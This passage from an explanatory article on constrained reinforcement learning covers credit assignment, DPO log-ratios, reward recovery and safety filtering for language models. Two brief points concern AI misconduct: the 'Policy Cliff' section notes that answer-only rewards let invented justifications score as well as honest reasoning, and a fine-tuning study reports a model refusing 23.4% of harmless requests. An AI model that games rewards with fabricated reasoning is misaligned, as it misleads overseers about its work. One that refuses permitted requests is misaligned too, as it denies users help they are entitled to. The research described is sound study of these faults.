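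One test used a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles, each adding a cost of 1 when stepped on. The agent could perceive only its own position, so it had to find the obstacles and the goal by moving around. Both were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edges in the tests. Over successive test episodes, the agent's reward rose and its costs fell. It also earned more reward when the cost limit was higher, and nearly all episodes stayed within the limit. Tests on simulated robots gave similar results. A competing method that updated its weights during the test earned high rewards in some tasks but did not reduce its violations.

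Moeini and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if their training converges, the resulting policy earns the most reward possible within the cost budget. The proof concerns expected costs, so individual episodes can exceed the budget. It also doesn't guarantee that training will converge or that the network will generalise to unfamiliar tasks.

Most of the work comes before deployment, when the designer has to build a wide range of training tasks that include cost signals. Afterwards, the weights don't change, so learning a new rule can't erase old skills. But someone still has to supply a cost signal whenever the agent breaks the rule, and the agent learns where the rule applies from those signals. A railway agent of this kind would probably have to cross at M at least once before it learned to take the footbridge.

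## Do these findings hold for language models?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probabilities for that token. An action only adds a token to the text, so the transitions are known and involve no chance. The reward usually comes at the end, when a reward model or an automatic checker scores the whole response, and designers usually don't discount it.

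In a simple text version of the railway task, a model gives directions in two words. It first writes "short" or "long". After "short" it writes "cross" or "wait", and after "long" it always writes "continue". The responses earn the same returns as in the original task, which are 9 for "short cross", 8.1 for "long continue" and 0 for "short wait".

### How credit reaches single tokens

A critic for a language model estimates the final score an unfinished response will get. The advantage of a token is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. If the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.2 after a line of algebra, that line has an advantage of −0.4.

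PPO blends these differences with the final score using the λ-weighting described earlier. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives about 0.95 as the usual λ for training on human feedback. At that setting, the gap between the final score and the critic's last estimate gets a weight of only 0.006 for a token 100 places earlier, so credit for the early parts of a long response depends almost entirely on the critic. For tasks with checkable answers, most methods keep λ close to 1 and use the critic, if they have one, only as a baseline.

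Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for such tasks, has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is the response's score minus the group's average. If the model writes each of the three railway responses once, the average score is 5.7, and the advantages are 3.3 for "short cross", 2.4 for "long continue" and −5.7 for "short wait". The token "short" receives both 3.3 and −5.7, so the update makes it less probable overall. This is right while the model still waits half the time, but wrong once it has learned to cross. Similarly, an error in the last line of a long proof lowers the advantage of every correct line before it.

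GRPO works well in practice despite this, and Cheng, Huang and Qiu (2026) suggest why in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*. They found that good and bad responses contain similar proportions of tokens whose probabilities rise during training. They propose that opposing signals cancel on tokens that both kinds of response share, so the effect is strongest on tokens specific to one kind. In the example, the two signals for "short" partly cancel, while "cross" receives only the positive signal, 3.3, and "wait" only the negative one, −5.7. They therefore recommend keeping responses to the same prompt in the same update and balancing successes with failures.

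Another option is to estimate values by sampling. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes VinePPO, which stops at a point in a response, writes several new endings and averages their scores. This avoids the errors of a learned critic, and VinePPO beat PPO on two sets of mathematics problems. But it takes a lot of computation. Estimating values at 100 points with eight endings each requires 800 extra endings, and each estimate still has a standard error of about 0.18 if half of all endings succeed.

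Wen and colleagues instead rely on the critic alone where it has proved accurate. Their method, AC2, takes the beginning of an old response, samples several continuations of up to 10,000 tokens, and has the critic score each resulting partial solution. The critic is the language model itself, prompted to give a rating from 0 to 1. AC2 uses these ratings only for problems on which the critic's recent error was small and the model has already found a correct solution, which the critic can use as a reference. For other problems, it finishes every response and uses the real score.

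The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,200 Olympiad proof problems. On a separate test of 60 problems, GRPO peaked at 18.5%, and AC2 passed that score with 2.5 times less computation for generating text. AC2 peaked at 20.6%, but this gain is small for a test of that size, so the reduction in computation is the clearer result. Progress stalled earlier when they removed the accuracy check or shortened the continuations to 2,000 tokens.

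GRPO leaves a designer with only a policy after training, whereas a model trained with AC2 can still estimate how well an unfinished response will score.

### The relation behind direct preference optimisation

Training on human feedback usually starts from a reference model π_ref, which has already learned to imitate good responses. The designer then maximises the reward r(x, y) of response y to prompt x, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy for this objective is

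$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write the objective for any policy π in terms of π*. It equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*, and this is largest when the two policies are the same. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

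The last term depends only on the prompt, so the scaled log-ratio of the two models gives the same ranking of responses to a prompt, and the same differences between them, as the reward does.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this relation to train a model without a separate reward model. It assumes that the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Training then adjusts the model until its log-ratios predict people's choices.

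Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extend the relation to tokens. If s′ is the text after adding token a to s, then

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

The right-hand side is the token's advantage in a task whose values include the future KL penalty. When the reward comes only at the end, r(s, a) is 0 for every token but the last. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives the matching recursion for the values, which works backwards from the finished response:

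$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{V^*(s')/\beta}.$$

Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives equal probabilities to both options at each choice. The trained railway model then looks like this:

| Token | Reference probability | Trained probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 50% | 55.2% | 0.098 |
| long | 50% | 44.8% | −0.109 |
| cross, after "short" | 50% | 99.99% | 0.693 |
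| wait, after "short" | 50% | 0.01% | −8.307 |
| continue, after "long" | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The value of the prompt is 8.209. Adding the log-ratios for "short" and "cross" gives 9, the correct reward. The same calculation gives 8.1 for "long continue" and 0 for "short wait". Although training used one score per response, the log-ratio for "wait" accounts for most of the low reward for "short wait".

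Rafailov and colleagues looked for this effect in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The log-ratios changed mainly at the incorrect tokens. This single example does not show how often log-ratios identify errors. Reinforced Token Optimization, a method summarised in *ARCA* (2026), uses the log-ratios from DPO as a reward for each token and then trains with PPO.

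### What is lost without the reference model

A designer who has only the trained model can calculate the log-probability of a response, but not its log-ratio. The log-probability combines the reward with the reference model's habits. Suppose the reference railway model had written "long" 90% of the time. After the same training, the model would write "long" 88% of the time, and a designer who looked only at its probabilities would conclude that "long" is better by about 2. The log-ratios would correctly show that "short" is better by about 0.2.

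A language model computes numbers called logits and then turns them into probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues show that these logits are optimal Q-values for some reward. But the probabilities don't determine that reward uniquely, because potential shaping can change the reward without changing the probabilities.

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) nevertheless derive a reward from a single model's logits. Their "endogenous reward" ranks complete responses to the same prompt by log-probability, so it favours text that resembles the training data. They report that it beat using a model as a judge and sometimes beat reward models trained on human preferences. Because the true reward remains ambiguous, they bound only the error in comparisons between two responses. The bound grows with response length and can exceed 1, the largest error possible. For example, it is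 2.5 for a 500-token response if log-probabilities are off by up to 0.01 per token and the scale parameter is 1.

Log-ratios can also be inaccurate measures of reward for unfamiliar text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) attributes this to their dependence on specific tokens. Training a model to prefer one response can lower the implied reward of another with the same meaning but different wording. A separate reward model, which scores the network's internal representation of the text, is less sensitive to wording.

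### Recovering a reward from samples

A designer may have access to a model's responses but not its probabilities. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the reward from two small models that had learned to avoid toxic language. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with roughly 85% accuracy. However, the method compared non-toxic responses from the trained model with toxic ones from the original, so the data already separated the two kinds of text.

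*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by mixing one response from the trained model with several from the baseline model and training a new network to pick out the trained model's response. The best score for this task is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for a response, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so the network approximates the DPO relation from samples alone. It recovers the reward divided by β, so the reward's scale is unknown unless the designer knows β.

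Tests of the method on Llama-2-7B used five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of pairwise comparisons. In a stricter test, new models were trained on the recovered rewards. A judge preferred their responses to those of the original trained models in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

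These results are useful for auditing a model, but less useful for adding rules. Both tests concern behaviour like that of the two models that supplied the samples. A new rule may push the model towards responses that neither of them produces, and the samples do not determine the reward for those responses.

### When a small change in reward changes the policy abruptly

Even an accurate reward may not predict behaviour well. Xu (2025) shows in *The Policy Cliff* that if no reward changes by more than Δ, no optimal Q-value changes by more than Δ/(1 − γ). The optimal policy, however, can change abruptly wherever two actions are almost equally good. In the original railway task, if the reward for continuing from B rises from 11.1 to 11.2, the value of the long route rises from 8.99 to 9.07. This exceeds the short route's value of 9, so the greedy agent switches from the short route to the long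 one.

Near-ties are common in language because many different responses can earn the same score. If the reward depends only on the final answer, honest reasoning earns the same score as a shortcut followed by an invented justification. Xu argues that this explains several known failures, and that a small bonus for correct format or a small penalty for length can decide such ties. By the same logic, a mild penalty for breaking a new rule could greatly change the responses to some prompts and have no visible effect on others.

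Randomness in the policy smooths out the jumps. Xu proves that with an entropy bonus of weight α, the probabilities in any state shift by at most Δ/(2α(1 − γ)) in total. This limit is infinite without discounting, which is the usual case for language models. But if the reward comes only at the end, the same argument gives a limit of Δ/(2β) for a model trained with a KL penalty of weight β. If Δ = 0.1 and β = 1, at most 5% of the probability can move to other tokens at each step. If β = 0.05, the limit is 100%, which allows any change.

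### Adding a constraint while the model writes

A designer can also leave the model unchanged and adjust its token probabilities as it writes. Banning single tokens has the same weakness as an action filter. If the designer bans "cross" in the text version of the railway, the model still writes "short" 55% of the time and then has to write "wait".

To catch the problem earlier, the designer needs a value function for the rule. Let V(s′) be the probability that the finished response will be safe if the original model continues from s′. A common method reweights each token's probability by this value:

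$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,e^{w V(s')}.$$

If the designer has a predicted cost instead, the exponent is negative. After "short", the railway model almost always crosses, so the value of "short" is about 0.0001, while the value of "long" is 1. With w = 5, the probability of "short" falls from 55% to 0.8%. But when the model does write "short", it still crosses 98% of the time, because a weight of 5 is too small to offset its tendency to cross.

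The formula also leaves out the reweighting of later tokens. Residual Q-learning accounts for it. For a single safety score of 0 or 1, it replaces the factor $e^{wV}$ with $1 - V + V e^{w}$. With w = 5, a token that leads to a safe response half the time gets a factor of about 75 instead of 12.

In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) use a threshold instead. They remove every token whose value is below c and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. With c = 0.5, the railway model can no longer write "short", so it always takes the long route. They prove that with exact values, the filtered model is at least as safe as the original from every text it can reach. It also can't run out of permitted tokens if the prompt has a value of at least c. This is because the value of a text is the average over its possible next tokens, so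 at least one of them must have a value at least that high.

A low threshold also limits how often the filter disturbs safe responses. For a prompt that the original model answers safely 90% of the time, the filter disturbs at most 11% of safe responses when c = 0.5 and at most 3% when c = 0.2. Learned values are inexact, so Einbinder and colleagues calibrate the threshold on a separate set of safe responses.

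In practice, a small network reads the language model's internal state and predicts whether the response will end up safe. The method samples a batch of candidate tokens and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest value, much as the normative supervisor falls back on the lesser evil. The researchers tested models with up to about 8 billion parameters on three sets of prompts. The table gives the share of harmless responses in one of their comparisons:

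| Prompts | Original model | Reweighting | Threshold | Threshold, very noisy values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 89.5% |

Each figure for the two methods has a standard error of about 2 or 3 percentage points, so only the difference on PKU-SafeRLHF is clearly more than chance. The noise in the last column had twice the standard deviation of the values. The threshold still worked well despite this noise because an error matters only when it moves a token across it.

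The filtered responses stayed closer to the original model's than those of competing methods, and were about as helpful or more so. Filtering required about as much computation as the other methods. All of them require more than ordinary generation because they evaluate candidate tokens at every step. The evaluation is weakened by using the same language model to label the value network's training data and judge the results. If that model misses a kind of harm, the filter probably will too, and the evaluation will not detect the problem.

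Searching for a good response takes less computation with a model trained with DPO, because the model's own probabilities already reflect the learned reward. Rafailov and colleagues kept the five most probable partial summaries at each step instead of one. The share of the model's summaries that were preferred to the human-chosen ones rose by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and their quality fell, which suggests that the search had begun to exploit errors in the learned reward. This kind of search also can't add a rule that was absent from the preference data.

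### Safety fine-tuning

Further training puts the constraint into the model's weights, so generating text takes no more computation than before. Einbinder and colleagues note that training is expensive, that it can reduce the model's general abilities or undo earlier safety training, and that the designer has to repeat it whenever the objective or the underlying model changes. By contrast, a change to a threshold takes effect immediately.

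Beigi and colleagues show what targeted fine-tuning can achieve. Their starting point was a model that had learned to refuse too often, because its reward model favoured cautious phrases. They split the recovered reward into interpretable features and used known examples of the fault to find the features responsible. They then trained the model again on a corrected reward, with a KL penalty:

| Training | Refuses harmless requests | Refuses harmful requests |
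|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Faulty features removed from the reward | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Faulty features penalised | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Limit on the faulty features' contribution | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Imitating the model's own best responses | 11.5% | 90.2% |

The limit works like the Lagrangian methods in the previous section. Imitation, which needs no reinforcement learning, achieved about 80% of the improvement with half the computation. Scores on general ability tests stayed within 3% of the original.

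This experiment relaxed an excessive rule instead of adding a new one. A Q-function alone does not contain enough information to separate a learned fault from the rest of the reward, but the experiment separated them by using 100 to 500 labelled examples to supply what was missing. The researchers note that someone has to know what the fault looks like before collecting such examples.

Einbinder and colleagues did not compare their filter with fine-tuning, and the two studies measured different things, so the figures do not show which approach is safer.

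### Known transitions and an enormous number of states

Filters fail in text for the same reason as on the railway, looking ahead helps in both, and critics are still unreliable where they have little data. But a language model can discard a draft and start again before anyone reads it, which a railway agent that has walked to M cannot do. If the model was already optimal for the original reward and KL penalty, sampling complete responses and keeping the first one that obeys the rule gives exactly the best policy under the rule for that reward and penalty. The designer doesn't need a critic or have to know the reward. With crossing banned, the railway model would write "long continue" more than 99.9% of the time, after 2.2 drafts on average. The method becomes impractical when nearly every draft breaks the rule. If only one response in 10,000 is acceptable, it needs 10,000 drafts on average.

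For plain text, the designer has a perfect model that shields and policy fixes can use. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, so no algorithm can list the states from which a violation is unavoidable. The number of states also makes it infeasible to compute strategy templates, the convex hull for restraining bolts, or SafeAdapt's list of unsafe actions in every state. For language models, learned estimates must replace these calculations, and the guarantees then depend on how good the estimates are.

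Rules are also harder to define for language models. "The agent crossed at M" is either true or false, but a person or another model has to judge whether a response is harmful. Einbinder and colleagues' guarantee covers the judge's label, so it can hold even when the judge is wrong.

The model loses the advantage of known transitions when it acts as an agent that sends messages, runs programs or talks to a user. The next state then includes a reply that the designer cannot predict, and an action such as deleting a file can't be discarded like a draft. The model is then like the railway agent, but with far more states and usually no map.
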